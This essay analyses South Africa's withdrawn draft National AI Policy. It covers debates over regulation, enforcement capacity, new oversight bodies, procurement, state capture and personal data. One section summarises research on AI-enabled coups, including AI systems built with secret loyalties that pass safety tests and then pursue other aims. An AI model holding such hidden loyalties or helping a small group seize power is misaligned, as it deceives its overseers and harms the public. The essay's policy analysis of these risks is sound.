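In *Putting AI to work for South Africans*, Fourie (2026) also put growth ahead of supervision, but he cared more about people using AI than about South Africa building it. Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, wrote the research note for the Bureau for Economic Research (BER) shortly after the draft's withdrawal. He argued that a country gains from a new technology mostly when it spreads through ordinary firms and they reorganise their work around it. He cited an American study which estimated that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to its users beyond what they pay, roughly twelve times what the providers earn.

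If most of the benefit goes to users, South Africa could gain a lot from AI that other countries build. Masie had warned that remaining "merely a consumer" would be catastrophic for jobs. The American estimate measures how much people would accept to give up their AI tools and leaves out the wages of anyone those tools replace, so it doesn't refute his warning. But it suggests that cheap access to foreign models is worth having even if no local industry develops.

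Fourie used three sources to show that adoption is already well advanced. In a BER survey in early 2026, 95 per cent of managers and professionals used AI during the working week, as did 91 per cent of those who answered as private individuals. In a survey by Visa and Discovery Bank, 43 per cent of respondents paid for an AI subscription. Usage data from Anthropic showed that South Africans mostly used its Claude model for software work and tutoring.

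These figures are weak evidence of AI use in the country as a whole, as Fourie pointed out. The BER survey had 358 respondents, all registered users of an economic research website who chose to answer questions about AI. Visa and Discovery Bank surveyed 1,000 credit card holders who earned more than R100,000 a year. Fourie writes that more than 90 per cent of unemployed respondents use AI, but that was eleven of twelve people. The surveys show that AI use is common among educated, connected South Africans, but not how common it is among the 12 million people Masie was worried about.

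Thirty-five per cent of the managers surveyed said AI had raised their productivity by at least five per cent over the past three years, while 82 per cent expected a gain of that size over the next three. Fourie thought this gap plausible because firms often take years to adapt to a new technology.

He made five proposals for the next policy. The government should provide cheaper internet access and ease exchange controls. It should halve the number of proposed institutions and publish rules for the appointments, budgets and closure of the rest before creating them. It should fund a few narrow projects, such as a tool to help doctors in a public hospital, and have independent evaluators judge them. The national statistics agency should measure how people use AI, which would remove the need for a monitoring centre. Universities and colleges should add AI to their existing courses instead of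 designing new qualifications.

Fourie understated what the draft offered on internet access and exchange controls. He listed both among the long-standing obstacles that it "does not propose to change", although the DCDT had proposed the exchange-control review and low-cost, high-speed internet in rural areas. Exchange controls also seem to be a minor obstacle to ordinary use, since so many of the cardholders in his own figures already pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The controls presumably matter more to companies that sell software or move intellectual property abroad.

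Fourie gave a better reason than Masie for keeping early rules light. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a rule that a multinational with a legal department can afford to follow may be too expensive for a start-up with three engineers. He still favoured a legal regime in the meantime that registers AI systems acting on someone's behalf and ties each one to a named, accountable person or company.

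### Whether regulation can wait

The main difficulty for Masie's claim that "you cannot govern what you have not built" is that foreign AI is widely used. A South African bank that uses an American model to assess loans can treat applicants unfairly whether or not a local company could have built the model. The government can regulate the bank even if it has little influence over the developer. In warning about lost jobs, Masie also assumes that foreign AI will affect South Africans before they have an AI industry of their own.

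The DCDT had made part of this reply before Masie wrote. In section 5.3 it considered a strategy that put the economy first, and warned that without strong oversight this could worsen inequality and leave displaced workers behind. It also wanted foreign AI providers to meet local accountability standards. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which small local firms could test products under supervision, and wanted regulators to apply all rules to start-ups flexibly. In principle, this would let rules and industry develop together, but its success would depend on whether the regulators had the staff to run the sandboxes.

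Masie claimed, without citing dates or cases, that every country that has attracted AI investment put infrastructure and incentives first, with governance second or in parallel. Canada and Singapore, which he praised for committing substantial funds, roughly fit this pattern. Both launched national AI funding programmes in 2017. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework in 2019, and Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022 that never became law. However, both countries already had general data protection laws, so their AI companies were subject to some rules as they developed.

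The countries Masie's founders moved to fit his argument less well. The Netherlands applies the European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, although some of the founders may have arrived before it took effect. DLA Piper lists Rwanda, which Masie called "regulatory-light", among the African countries that have already adopted a national AI policy. These examples suggest that founders care a great deal about money and computing power, as Masie said, but they do not show that a country must postpone its rules to attract founders.

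There is a good case for settling some rules for data centres first. Schutters reported that Cape Town residents objected to a planned data centre on golf course land, and that the provincial premier, Alan Winde, called their reaction uninformed. Redi Tlhabi (2026), in *Eskom wants a place in AI's revolution*, argued that the government must stop such investments from shifting costs and risks onto households. Bizcommunity's *AI data centres could make electricity more expensive* contains a similar call for regulation. If the government gives data centres cheap electricity, other customers or taxpayers may have to cover the difference. If supply runs short around 2030, someone will have to decide whose power to cut. These issues are much easier to settle before an investor signs a contract than after the data centre is running.

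## The view that the rules could not be enforced, and the dispute over new regulators

Kaveer Beharee, the founder of Ubiquity AI, doubted that anyone in South Africa could enforce rules for the AI industry. In the Daily Maverick article of 14 April, he told Schutters that a policy without "credible, technically capable, adequately resourced enforcement" was theatre.

### Beharee's argument

Beharee objected to the plan to have existing regulators, such as the Information Regulator and ICASA, oversee AI. He said they already lacked the staff and technical knowledge to enforce current laws, citing POPIA as an example. He wanted "an independent, properly funded AI regulatory authority with prosecutorial power", and said the policy was a joke without one. Schutters thought he had a good point about the regulators, but credited the draft with following guidance from the OECD and Unesco.

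The Information Regulator enforces POPIA, so trouble enforcing it is weak evidence about ICASA. Beharee's comments to Daily Maverick were also brief, and he gave no figures for either regulator.

After the withdrawal, Beharee (2026) set out his objections more fully in *Ubiquity AI on the withdrawal of South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He wrote that his company had formally responded to the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies and had separately raised its concerns with Parliament. His main complaint now was that the draft was "dangerously light on technical requirements". South Africa imports its AI, so foreign companies choose the data that models learn from. People abroad, who may not know South Africa's languages or circumstances, then label that data and rate the models' answers, which can add more bias to any already in the data. Beharee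 thought that a government gives up part of its sovereignty when it relies on systems it did not build and cannot audit.

He criticised the DCDT for proposing commissions, ethics boards and ombudspersons before it had answered basic questions about engineering and data, and he did not repeat his demand for a regulator that can prosecute. This criticism is compatible with what he told Schutters, since a regulator needs technical standards before it can punish anyone for breaking them. But it also implies that the government should not create that regulator until the standards exist.

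### The authority in the draft

The draft did include an AI Regulatory Authority, but the proposal fell short of Beharee's three conditions of independence, money and power. The DCDT wanted the Authority to audit and certify AI systems but did not mention fines, prosecution or the power to order a company to stop using a system. The draft called the Ethics Board independent but did not describe the Authority that way, and it included no budget for either body.

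The Authority could still have had real power if companies needed its certificates to operate. The DCDT raised a similar option, a licensing requirement for high-risk AI that standards bodies would help run. A regulator that can refuse a licence can keep a dangerous product off the market without winning a court case. Without a licence requirement, it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

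The power to prosecute would be harder to arrange. Section 179 of the Constitution gives a single national prosecuting authority the power to bring criminal cases on behalf of the state, so regulators normally refer cases to it. The Information Regulator, for example, can issue compliance orders, impose fines of up to R10 million and refer some matters for criminal prosecution, according to ITWeb. An AI regulator with similar powers would probably meet most of Beharee's demand. Those powers would need an Act of Parliament, which the DCDT had left as an option for some sectors.

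The DCDT had conceded much of Beharee's premise in section 2.2 of the draft, where it wrote that oversight institutions "often struggle to keep pace" with AI and that South Africa lacks the institutional capacity to deal with risks such as algorithmic bias. It proposed training for regulators, shared audit equipment and better technical skills at ICASA, but did not estimate how many people this would take.

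### Who would oversee what

Schutters took Beharee's criticism further, doubting that ICASA, the Information Regulator or the Competition Commission could audit machine-learning systems. Schutters expected that dividing oversight among them would create "a fragmented bureaucratic maze where no one is accountable". The law firm Werksmans similarly called seven new bodies on top of the existing regulators "a recipe for overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability".

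Dividing oversight can make sense, because a financial regulator that knows how banks assess loans, or a telecommunications regulator that knows how networks operate, can spot problems that a general AI inspector might miss. The DCDT assigned the regulators' responsibilities in section 4.7. ICASA would cover AI in networks and broadcasting, including the systems that recommend programmes and target advertisements, and would require its licensees to assess the effects of high-risk systems. The Information Regulator would handle privacy, the Competition Commission would handle fairness in digital markets, and the financial regulators would handle AI in fintech.

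The division works less well outside those industries. The DCDT named education, healthcare and agriculture as its critical sectors, but its proposed Regulatory Forum has no regulator for any of them. Two of the Forum's seven members, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research and the trade department, are not primarily regulators. If a hospital's diagnostic software worked badly for some groups of patients, the Information Regulator could examine how the hospital used their data, but it is unclear who would examine the quality of the diagnosis. That task would presumably fall to the new Authority, which makes the Authority's lack of powers more serious.

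Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the existing regulators' oversight as another matter that the DCDT deliberately left open for comment. Inviting comment is a reasonable way to settle the details of an audit, but it is less reasonable for deciding who has the final word when the Authority and an existing regulator disagree, because people in one sector cannot settle that for the others.

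*Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, a review by Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, had already criticised the government's earlier framework for not assigning specific responsibilities. It also warned of strained budgets and unclear funding for new structures. The DCDT responded by naming many more institutions in the draft, and made some progress on responsibilities but almost none on funding.

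Schutters also worried that the Commission and the Ethics Board might not be independent, because the DCDT had not settled their legal form. Leaving it unsettled could allow political interference or regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that oversees it. The Authority faces the same risk, because the DCDT would oversee compliance alongside it and the first outcome the department wanted from the policy was greater use of AI.

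### The clause on black boxes

Many AI systems are "black boxes", whose individual decisions even their developers cannot readily explain. A large neural network may use millions or billions of numerical settings to turn a loan application into a score, and no single setting corresponds to a reason the bank could give the applicant.

Schutters objected to a clause in section 9.6.2.1, where the DCDT wrote that because advanced systems may be less transparent, South Africa "should carefully select use cases which require regulatory oversight" and should not reject every system without transparent processes. Schutters argued that this gives developers of opaque models "a free pass from transparency requirements", since they need only claim that their systems are too advanced to regulate.

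The clause is narrower than that. It leaves the selection to "South Africa", presumably the government or a regulator, rather than to the developer. It also makes oversight depend on what people use a system for, so a neural network that recommends songs might escape oversight while a similar one that assesses loans would not. The part in brackets rules out a general ban on opaque systems. Few governments would want so strict a rule, because it would cover most modern AI in use.

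Other parts of the draft contradict Schutters's reading more directly. The next sentence of the same clause requires frequent impact assessments and tests for bias. In section 4.8 the DCDT wants explainable AI for high-risk uses, and in section 7.1 it requires developers to explain their systems' outputs sufficiently, especially in credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare. Section 7.2 requires high-risk and public-sector systems to be auditable. Just above the black-box clause, the department writes that developers must give affected people clear outputs they can understand and challenge.

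Schutters was nevertheless right that the clause is ambiguous. The DCDT did not specify who would select the uses that need oversight, or by what criteria. It also did not define "sufficient" explainability, so a bank might argue that a one-line notice listing income and credit history is enough. The draft also does not settle what happens when a system is both high-risk and impossible to explain. If an opaque program detected cancer more accurately than any explainable one, the rule on high-risk uses would seem to forbid it, while the black-box clause warns against rejecting it only because it is opaque. A developer could exploit this uncertainty but would not be automatically exempt.

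Regulators can also check a system without being able to explain it. An auditor could submit pairs of loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's neighbourhood or home language, and compare the scores. If one group consistently does worse, the auditor has evidence of bias. The test requires access to the system and staff who can design the comparison properly. The clause would therefore matter much less if South Africa had a capable auditor, and Beharee's argument is stronger on this point.

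### The Information Regulator's record

The Information Regulator is the best test of Beharee's claim, because it enforces the law that already covers many uses of AI. It has legal authority, and its *Annual Performance Plan 2026/27* (2026) describes it as an independent body, subject only to the law and the Constitution.

Money is a bigger problem. Before one recent financial year, an official told ITWeb that the regulator's budget would rise to R135 million, with 70 per cent going to salaries, and that this was still not enough. That leaves about R40 million for everything else, including court cases against organisations that dispute their fines. The official said the regulator needed enough money to fight these cases.

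The Information Regulator's workload has grown quickly. Its *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) counts 1,727 reports of data breaches in 2024/25 and estimates 2,500 for the following year. In *InfoReg concerned by 'alarming' rate of data breaches*, Mzekandaba (2026) reported that organisations filed 1,220 reports between April and the end of August 2026. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the regulator, expected more than 3,000 by the end of the financial year. Part of the increase may come from organisations reporting breaches more reliably, which would be a success for the law, but the regulator still has to deal with the reports.

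Formal enforcement has been much rarer. The regulator issued its first enforcement notice of 2026 on 22 May, to a Johannesburg college whose employees had complained, according to *Information Regulator*, a guide by the law firm Michalsons. Comparing the number of notices directly with the number of breach reports would be unfair, because most reports do not call for a notice and investigations take time. Still, one notice in almost five months is very few for a regulator responsible for the whole economy.

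The regulator has also struggled in court over its objection to the education department publishing the results of matric, the school-leaving examination. The High Court set aside the regulator's notices against the department in December 2025 and refused leave to appeal in June 2026, Michalsons reported, though the regulator is still pursuing the case. The case shows how a regulator with little money can spend years on a single dispute with another part of the government, although losing a dispute about the meaning of POPIA is not evidence that it lacks technical skill.

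Compliance is also poor with the access-to-information law, which the Information Regulator took over from another body in 2021. The regulator's 2025/2026 plan records that 33 per cent of public bodies and only about 34,000 of two million private ones submitted annual reports for 2023/24. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says the regulator carried out 108 assessments on its own initiative, covering government departments, universities, political parties and listed companies. At that rate it can check only a tiny fraction of the organisations it oversees.

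None of these figures concerns AI. The most relevant evidence is about section 71 of POPIA, under which a company may not rely solely on automated profiling for a decision that has legal consequences for a person or affects them substantially. In its analysis of South African AI law, The Legal Quorum cites researchers who found the wording broad and unclear, and who noted that the regulator had issued neither guidelines nor codes of conduct on how to apply it. The DCDT wanted to use section 71 as a main tool for making AI explainable. Writing guidelines takes mostly legal work and costs far less than auditing algorithms, so their absence suggests that AI had not been a high priority. The regulator told ITWeb that it had detailed plans for AI but "can't pivot quickly to new things".

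There are signs of improvement. Burger-Smidt (2026), in *South Africa's Information Regulator*, thought the regulator's plans showed a firmer approach to enforcing POPIA, and Parliament has been filling empty posts. ITWeb's *Two candidates up for InfoReg membership* (2026) reported in June that the justice committee had recommended candidates for one full-time and one part-time member. Beharee's description of the Information Regulator seems broadly fair about money and staff. The regulator's technical literacy is harder to judge because it has hardly begun to apply POPIA to AI.

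### AI rules that other states could not enforce

Other governments have had the same problem. Chowdhury and Das (2026) compare AI policies in Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, published three days after Malatsi withdrew the draft. Both are former civil servants from Bangladesh, where the new AI policy also proposes seven regulatory bodies. They expect one of these planned authorities to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a government division, most of them without a background in machine learning.

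Ghana's 2023 AI strategy promised a new office and Indonesia's 2020 strategy promised an ethics council, but neither body exists yet. Rwanda's policy would cost an estimated US$76.5 million over five years, of which the government had raised US$1.2 million by 2023. Even the European Union has fallen behind. Its AI Office has around 140 staff, but only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their national enforcement bodies when Chowdhury and Das reviewed progress on an August 2025 deadline. They also cite a 40-country index in which high-income countries score more than 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on the ability to put AI regulation into practice.

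This supports Beharee's warning about theatre. Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforceable framework is itself harmful, because it misleads citizens into thinking they are protected and investors into thinking there is a working regulator. But most of their examples are bodies that governments announced and never opened, so the examples are better evidence about funding and follow-through than about what kind of regulator works. The Rwandan figure is also from the year the policy was approved, when most of the money might not yet have arrived.

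South Africa has at least one advantage over the countries in the comparison, in that its financial regulators have already begun to study AI. In November 2025, the Reserve Bank's Prudential Authority and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority published a joint report on how banks, insurers and fintech companies use it. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, over 45 per cent of participating banks planned to invest more than R30 million each in AI. Although the report is based on a survey rather than an audit, it gives those regulators a much better idea of where to look than a new body would have when it started.

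### Fewer bodies, one small office or one strong regulator

McLeod, Masie and Beharee all noted that the South African state has too few people and too little money for what it already does, but they drew different conclusions from this. McLeod doubted that the government could support seven new bodies, and Brand and Fourie, who shared this worry, proposed fewer. Masie wanted one small office, and Beharee wanted one powerful regulator. They disagreed because they had different ideas about what was scarce.

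Merging or dropping some of the bodies makes most sense if the main shortage is of money and managers, because lower overheads would leave more money for inspectors. The proposal assumes that the remaining body can do several jobs without neglecting any. Cost estimates for separate and shared offices and the record of earlier mergers would help test the proposal. For example, the government could compare compliance with the access-to-information law before and after the Information Regulator took responsibility for it. If compliance fell, merging functions may save money but weaken enforcement.

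The advocacy group Free SA reached a conclusion similar to McLeod's but for a different reason. According to ChannelWise's *Free SA highlights the dangers of overregulating AI*, the group told Parliament that the new institutions might duplicate existing functions and create barriers for start-ups and small businesses. More money would answer McLeod's objection, but on Free SA's view a well-funded regulator could be worse than a weak one because it would impose its costs more effectively.

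In proposing a small office, Masie assumes that South Africa mainly lacks people who understand the technology, and that the government should concentrate them in one place. Masie also assumes that the country can do without much new enforcement for now, either because serious harm from AI is still rare or because existing regulators can deal with it. Complaints data would be the best evidence of whether it can. If the Information Regulator and the financial regulators could resolve nearly all AI complaints under current law, an office that coordinates and advises them might be enough. The lack of guidance on section 71 counts against this, because people will struggle to complain effectively about automated decisions when nobody has explained what the law allows.

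Beharee's argument begins with the scarcity of resources, but the regulator he proposes would need the most. He assumes that a new authority could get money and experts that existing regulators cannot, though it would have to ask the same Treasury for funds and recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Baker McKenzie reported that even financial institutions are short of skilled AI professionals, and most of these institutions can presumably pay more than a regulator. A new authority might hire the few experts the Information Regulator has or hopes to employ.

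Beharee's case for a new regulator would be more convincing if the existing regulators were held back by their priorities or powers. The Information Regulator has thousands of data breaches to deal with, so AI will tend to come second, whereas a dedicated body would have no other work. A new regulator could also cover systems that do not process personal information, which fall outside POPIA. Examples include software that controls a water supply or an electricity grid, both of which the DCDT named as high-risk AI. To test Beharee's case, the government could ask existing regulators which AI cases they had dropped and why. If they mostly lacked the legal power to act, a new regulator would help, but if they mostly lacked staff, it would help only if it came with new money.

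Chowdhury and Das also recommend one well-funded regulator with real authority, but they want it to concentrate on two or three sectors. They also want governments to train civil servants before using AI and to make official databases work together. Their plan is a cheaper version of Beharee's proposal, and it would suit South Africa because the DCDT had already chosen three critical sectors that lack a clear AI overseer.

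People close to the Information Regulator also disagree about its role. At a webinar in May, Tlakula argued that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation and that specific AI rules should complement it, according to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026). Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the regulator's founding members, said in November that it should not become the AI regulator as well. He preferred an independent AI institute or regulator that would work with the Information Regulator on data matters, according to Mzekandaba's *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member* (2026). These positions are compatible, since POPIA could remain the main law on personal data while another body deals with the rest, but they would conflict if the government could fund only one of the two institutions.

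Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* accepts that having many regulators may fragment the rules and stretch scarce AI skills, but maintains that someone must be accountable for carrying out the policy. A shared team of technical auditors would address both concerns. It could test a bank's lending model for the financial regulators, then a broadcaster's advertising system for ICASA, and the regulator with legal authority over each company would decide what to do about the results. The DCDT came close to proposing this when it mentioned "shared audit infrastructure" and task teams from several sectors, but it spent only half a sentence on the idea, compared with a full page on the seven new bodies. The government could set up the team sooner than Beharee's authority because the team would not need its own power to fine or prosecute, though it would still depend on each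 regulator being willing to act.

The government's redraft seems to be moving away from a strong central regulator. In July, van Rooyen (2026), in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, reported that the government would provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. This could reduce the overlap between institutions, but guidelines alone would not satisfy Beharee. They would also fall short of the enforceable regulation, based on the Constitution, that a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis argues for, as van Rooyen (2026) described in September in *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa*.

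Parliament may matter more to Beharee's proposal than the redraft does. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported in late November that a parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

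## The view that the draft left state power and personal data unprotected

Nathan-Ross Adams worried about the government and anyone who might gain control of it, whereas Beharee and Schutters worried mainly about companies that no regulator could control. In an opinion piece in Daily Maverick on 29 April, three days after the withdrawal, Adams called the false references a "production failure" and argued that the draft's real fault was a design that made state capture easier. He expected this fault to outlast the draft because government departments were already buying AI tools without common standards. Two weeks earlier, Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a privacy lawyer at Werksmans, had raised the narrower concern that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had listed the right principles for protecting personal data but had not worked out how they apply to AI.

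### State capture

State capture happens when private interests gain control of public institutions and use them for profit. It goes further than bribing an official for a contract, because people who capture a state can choose the officials and change the rules. In South Africa the term mainly refers to the presidency of Jacob Zuma, from 2009 to 2018, and to the Guptas, a business family close to him.

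A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo investigated state capture and delivered its final report in June 2022. *The Zondo Commission* (2022), a summary by the research institute PARI, describes an inquiry into the Guptas' influence on cabinet appointments and the contracts and mining licences their companies received. The commission's checklist of the features of state capture, reprinted in Sowetan's *State capture was only the first step* (2023), includes improper influence over appointments and the manipulation of government decision-making. According to GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, the commission also set out to learn why some institutions were more vulnerable than others.

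Adams wrote that the Guptas had captured procurement, put loyalists in key posts and disabled the bodies that should have stopped them. Nearly 97 per cent of the R57 billion in tainted spending went through Eskom and the state transport company Transnet. The Guptas needed cooperative people in each institution, but if one company supplied AI to the tax service, the police, Home Affairs and the intelligence agencies, he argued, whoever controlled that company would have leverage over all of them. Such systems are cheap to adopt but very expensive to replace, so the government might discover the problem too late to switch.

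### The research on AI-enabled coups

Adams based part of his argument on research from April 2025 by Forethought, an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. The paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- AI systems loyal to one leader could replace soldiers and officials. A leader planning a coup normally needs these people's cooperation, and they can refuse.
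- Developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass safety tests and then pursue other aims once in use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI for tasks such as strategic planning and cyber operations.

Adams wrote that the draft "reproduces all three", though not yet in full. He did not show this for the loyal workforce or the secret loyalties. The three gaps he described concern procurement, oversight and visibility, and mostly relate to exclusive access. The Forethought paper is also about AI that is more capable than humans at most tasks, while the DCDT was planning chatbots and predictive tools for government offices.

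Section 9.6.1.1 of the draft addressed the risk of officials being replaced by a loyal AI workforce. In it, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) wrote that AI should not replace human decision-making, "particularly in critical government functions". The draft did less about secret loyalties, where an AI system is built to covertly serve someone's interests. It proposed cybersecurity rules to stop "bad actors" from altering how AI systems behave, but a developer can build in a hidden aim without breaching security. Red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its faults, might expose such an aim, but the DCDT listed it only as an option.

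The comparison with the Zuma years is more convincing than the comparison with coups, because it assumes only a dominant supplier and weak oversight. Adams's main remedy, which applies to both dangers, was to require the South African government to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, as the Forethought paper recommends.

### Procurement and data sovereignty

Adams wrote that the government could impose the requirement through a procurement policy, without new legislation. He also noted that the National Treasury's draft procurement regulations, published six days after the AI policy, contained nothing specific to AI. He read Regulation 14 as allowing a department to sign an AI contract with a single vendor without any minimum terms on data or technology transfer. He urged readers to comment by 15 June, a deadline the Treasury later extended to 15 July, according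 to SAnews' *Public comment period into draft Public Procurement Regulations extended* (2026).

Adams was right on his central point, but he overstated how little the draft contained on procurement. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had proposed standards for buying AI, public tools for tracking purchases, and stress tests for bias in government systems. Publishing contracts would make it easier for journalists to notice if one company was winning all of them, but nothing in these proposals would stop that company from winning or ensure that a department could leave a contract and take its data with it.

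Using several suppliers would not guarantee independence either. Three South African firms could each win a contract and all resell the same American model. A useful rule would have to cover who controls the underlying model and the computers it runs on, as well as who holds the contract.

Adams did not mention the draft's legal exemptions for buying directly from small firms and start-ups, the clause that most resembles the old route to capture. The exemptions make favouritism easier, and the DCDT proposed no limit on the size of such contracts.

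Adams had made a commercial version of his case before the draft was withdrawn, in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026). He described Huawei and Microsoft as competing to supply the continent's public sector. Huawei runs three data centres in South Africa, and Microsoft plans to spend another R5.4 billion there by the end of 2027. Adams wanted mandatory terms for foreign investments in computing above R500 million, and thought South Africa could insist on them because it has about 88 per cent of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals. The metals seem a doubtful source of leverage, since withholding them would hurt South African mines long before it hurt Microsoft. Access to the country's data centre market, the largest on the continent, would probably give it more leverage.

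In the same article, Adams wrote that the draft had no requirements for data sovereignty, the principle that a country's own laws should govern data about its people. In section 9.3.2.1, the DCDT called maintaining data sovereignty in public procurement "essential" and wanted to protect citizens' data whenever the government buys from outside suppliers. But Adams was right about the lack of requirements, because the draft did not oblige suppliers to store the data in South Africa or to refuse requests for it from foreign governments.

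### The Ethics Board and the missing register

Adams argued that the DCDT had created an ethics board and then stripped it of power, because it had not decided whether the board would be under government influence. More accurately, the department gave the board duties without the power to enforce them. In section 7.1, it expected the board to monitor compliance, conduct audits and assess whether AI systems are fair, but mentioned no penalties or binding orders that the board could use.

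He proposed that civil society should hold a majority of the seats and government no more than a quarter, and that removing a member should require two-thirds of the board. He contrasted Hungary, where the AI oversight council is advisory and sits inside a ministry, with Brazil, where the judiciary has mandatory reporting and involves the bar association and public prosecutors in oversight. His rules would make it harder for a minister to pack the board, but they would not stop the minister from cutting its budget, which he had named as a danger. They would also make bad members harder to remove.

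The third gap, he wrote, was that the Commission would have no way of knowing which large AI systems organisations were training or using. He wanted organisations to notify the Commission before any training run above a certain size, and compared this to controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons instead of inspecting stockpiles.

This proposal would reveal little in South Africa. Adams had written six days earlier that the country cannot develop frontier models, so the largest training runs take place abroad, where the Commission would have no authority. His examples of harm would also have fallen below a training threshold. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a cabinet, and Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused 40,000 workers of fraud. He noted that neither required sophisticated AI.

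A register of the AI systems that departments use would be more helpful, and the DCDT had proposed something close to one. In section 9.3.1 of the draft, it promised "mandatory reporting frameworks for AI deployments in the public sector", but it did not specify who would receive the reports or whether the police and intelligence services would have to file them.

### The Monitoring Centre and combined data

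Two proposals that Adams did not discuss give more cause for concern about state power. One is the Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre, which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies described in section 4.6(g) as a "central nerve-centre" for raising the efficiency of "all service delivery (and related) touchpoints in each sector of government and society".

The centre's stated purpose is to monitor services, not people. Comparing waiting times at clinics or the speed of passport applications would require only totals, and could do a lot of good. However, the words "and related" and "and society" have no clear limit, and could cover services delivered by a bank branch, a private school or a church food programme. The DCDT did not exclude these or say whether the centre could see individuals' records.

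The other proposal is an "AI cross-system intelligence integration mechanism". In section 8.1 the DCDT wrote that the mechanism would combine data from different sources "to provide a complete security and activity view". In section 8.2(e) the DCDT described it as a way to consolidate data from various sectors and improve decisions in real time.

The DCDT never stated whose security or whose activity it meant by a "security and activity view". Both passages are in the chapter on monitoring the policy, so the mechanism might only collect the indicators listed there, such as AI adoption rates and the results of bias tests. However, counting how many hospitals use AI does not require a "security and activity view". The department also named national security as an area for pilot projects in section 9.6.3, but left it out of the list of pilots that follows.

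Records that are harmless on their own can reveal a lot about a person when databases are combined. The tax service holds a person's income records, Home Affairs holds records of their relatives, and a traffic system may record where they drive. An official who can search all three could work out who is funding an opposition party or meeting a journalist. The DCDT did not propose this use of the records, but it also did not propose a safeguard against it, such as requiring a court order for searches across departments.

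POPIA would give incomplete protection because section 6 exempts processing by public bodies for national security, public safety and crime-fighting, to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. The act would therefore cover less of the mechanism's work if more of that work concerned security.

The draft did contain general safeguards. In section 1.3 the DCDT wrote that AI must not be used to violate certain constitutional rights, including privacy, political rights and fair administrative action. It made preserving democracy "a key focus" of AI development and required human rights impact assessments for all government AI systems. The Human Rights Commission would check that AI respects human rights, and people would receive plain-language notices when an AI system affected them. These provisions would help someone whom a program had wrongly refused a grant more than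 someone under secret observation, who would have no decision to challenge and probably no notice.

### Burger-Smidt on purpose limitation

Polity published Burger-Smidt's analysis on 13 April, twelve days before News24 reported the false references. She credited the DCDT with promising to enforce POPIA's eight conditions for lawful processing, and called the draft "a creditable piece of policy work". But she wrote that on privacy it "never seems to get beneath the surface", and gave purpose limitation as her first example.

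Purpose limitation means an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. Suppose a public clinic records test results to treat its patients. The province then uses the records to train a model that predicts who will miss an appointment, and the company that built the model adapts it to help insurers set premiums. Patients might well accept the appointment model, since it helps the clinic treat them, but few would have agreed to the insurance model. The insurance use is also difficult to undo, because deleting a patient's record does not remove what the model has learned from it.

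Burger-Smidt pointed out that developers routinely reuse training data in this way, and that the DCDT repeated the principle without explaining how to apply it. Section 15 of POPIA partly answers this by requiring any further use to be compatible with the original purpose, based on factors including how closely the purposes are related and the consequences for the person. The appointment model would probably pass this test, but the insurance model would probably fail. The test is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know during training what people will use it for.

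She also saw a conflict between data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than necessary) and the DCDT's plan for a "sustained national effort" to assemble large datasets. The department could have reduced the conflict by anonymising the data, since POPIA does not cover information that nobody can link back to a person, but it suggested this only for data about children.

She also objected that the DCDT did not explain how section 71 of POPIA, the rule on automated decisions, fits with the rights to object and to correct one's data. People in Britain can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and she feared that the draft's requirement of "sufficient" explainability would entrench a weaker standard. She thought South Africa's rules for sending data abroad, in section 72 of POPIA, were comparatively undeveloped and that the draft would not improve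 them.

The DCDT wanted foreign AI providers to meet local accountability standards, but it did not address what would happen if they denied that South African law applies to them. Tyronne McCrindle, who runs the public participation group Article One, wrote in the GroundUp article that Google and Meta both make this argument in their dispute with the Information Regulator.

### Personal data as a public good

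Burger-Smidt criticised the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies for treating non-private data as a public good. In the same clause, in section 9.2.2.1, the department also wrote that local personal data provides market intelligence and other advantages, and "thus it must be treated as a public good".

In economics, a public good is something everyone can use and no one can easily be excluded from, such as street lighting. Data protection law exists largely to restrict access to personal data. Applied literally, the clause would contradict the DCDT's promise, a few pages later, to enforce POPIA strictly. It would also open the clinic's records to anyone who had a use for them. The clause provides compensation for the public institutions that contribute data but not for the people the data describes.

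The department may have meant something milder, perhaps that South Africans as a whole should benefit from data that currently enriches a few companies. Elsewhere, the draft condemned "colonial-era data extraction practices". Or the clause may have been a drafting mistake. Either way, POPIA would have prevailed, because a policy cannot override an Act of Parliament. The greater risk was that officials would later cite the clause to justify amending the act or interpreting it loosely.

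### How much can wait for later regulation

In its explanatory note, the DCDT answered this kind of criticism by writing that a national policy should "identify the core principles that guide sectoral approaches" and cannot cover every aspect of AI. *South Africa's Draft National AI Policy* (Olivier and Ngidi, 2026), a law firm's commentary, similarly described the draft as setting out principles, institutions and ways of implementing them, rather than immediately regulating particular technologies.

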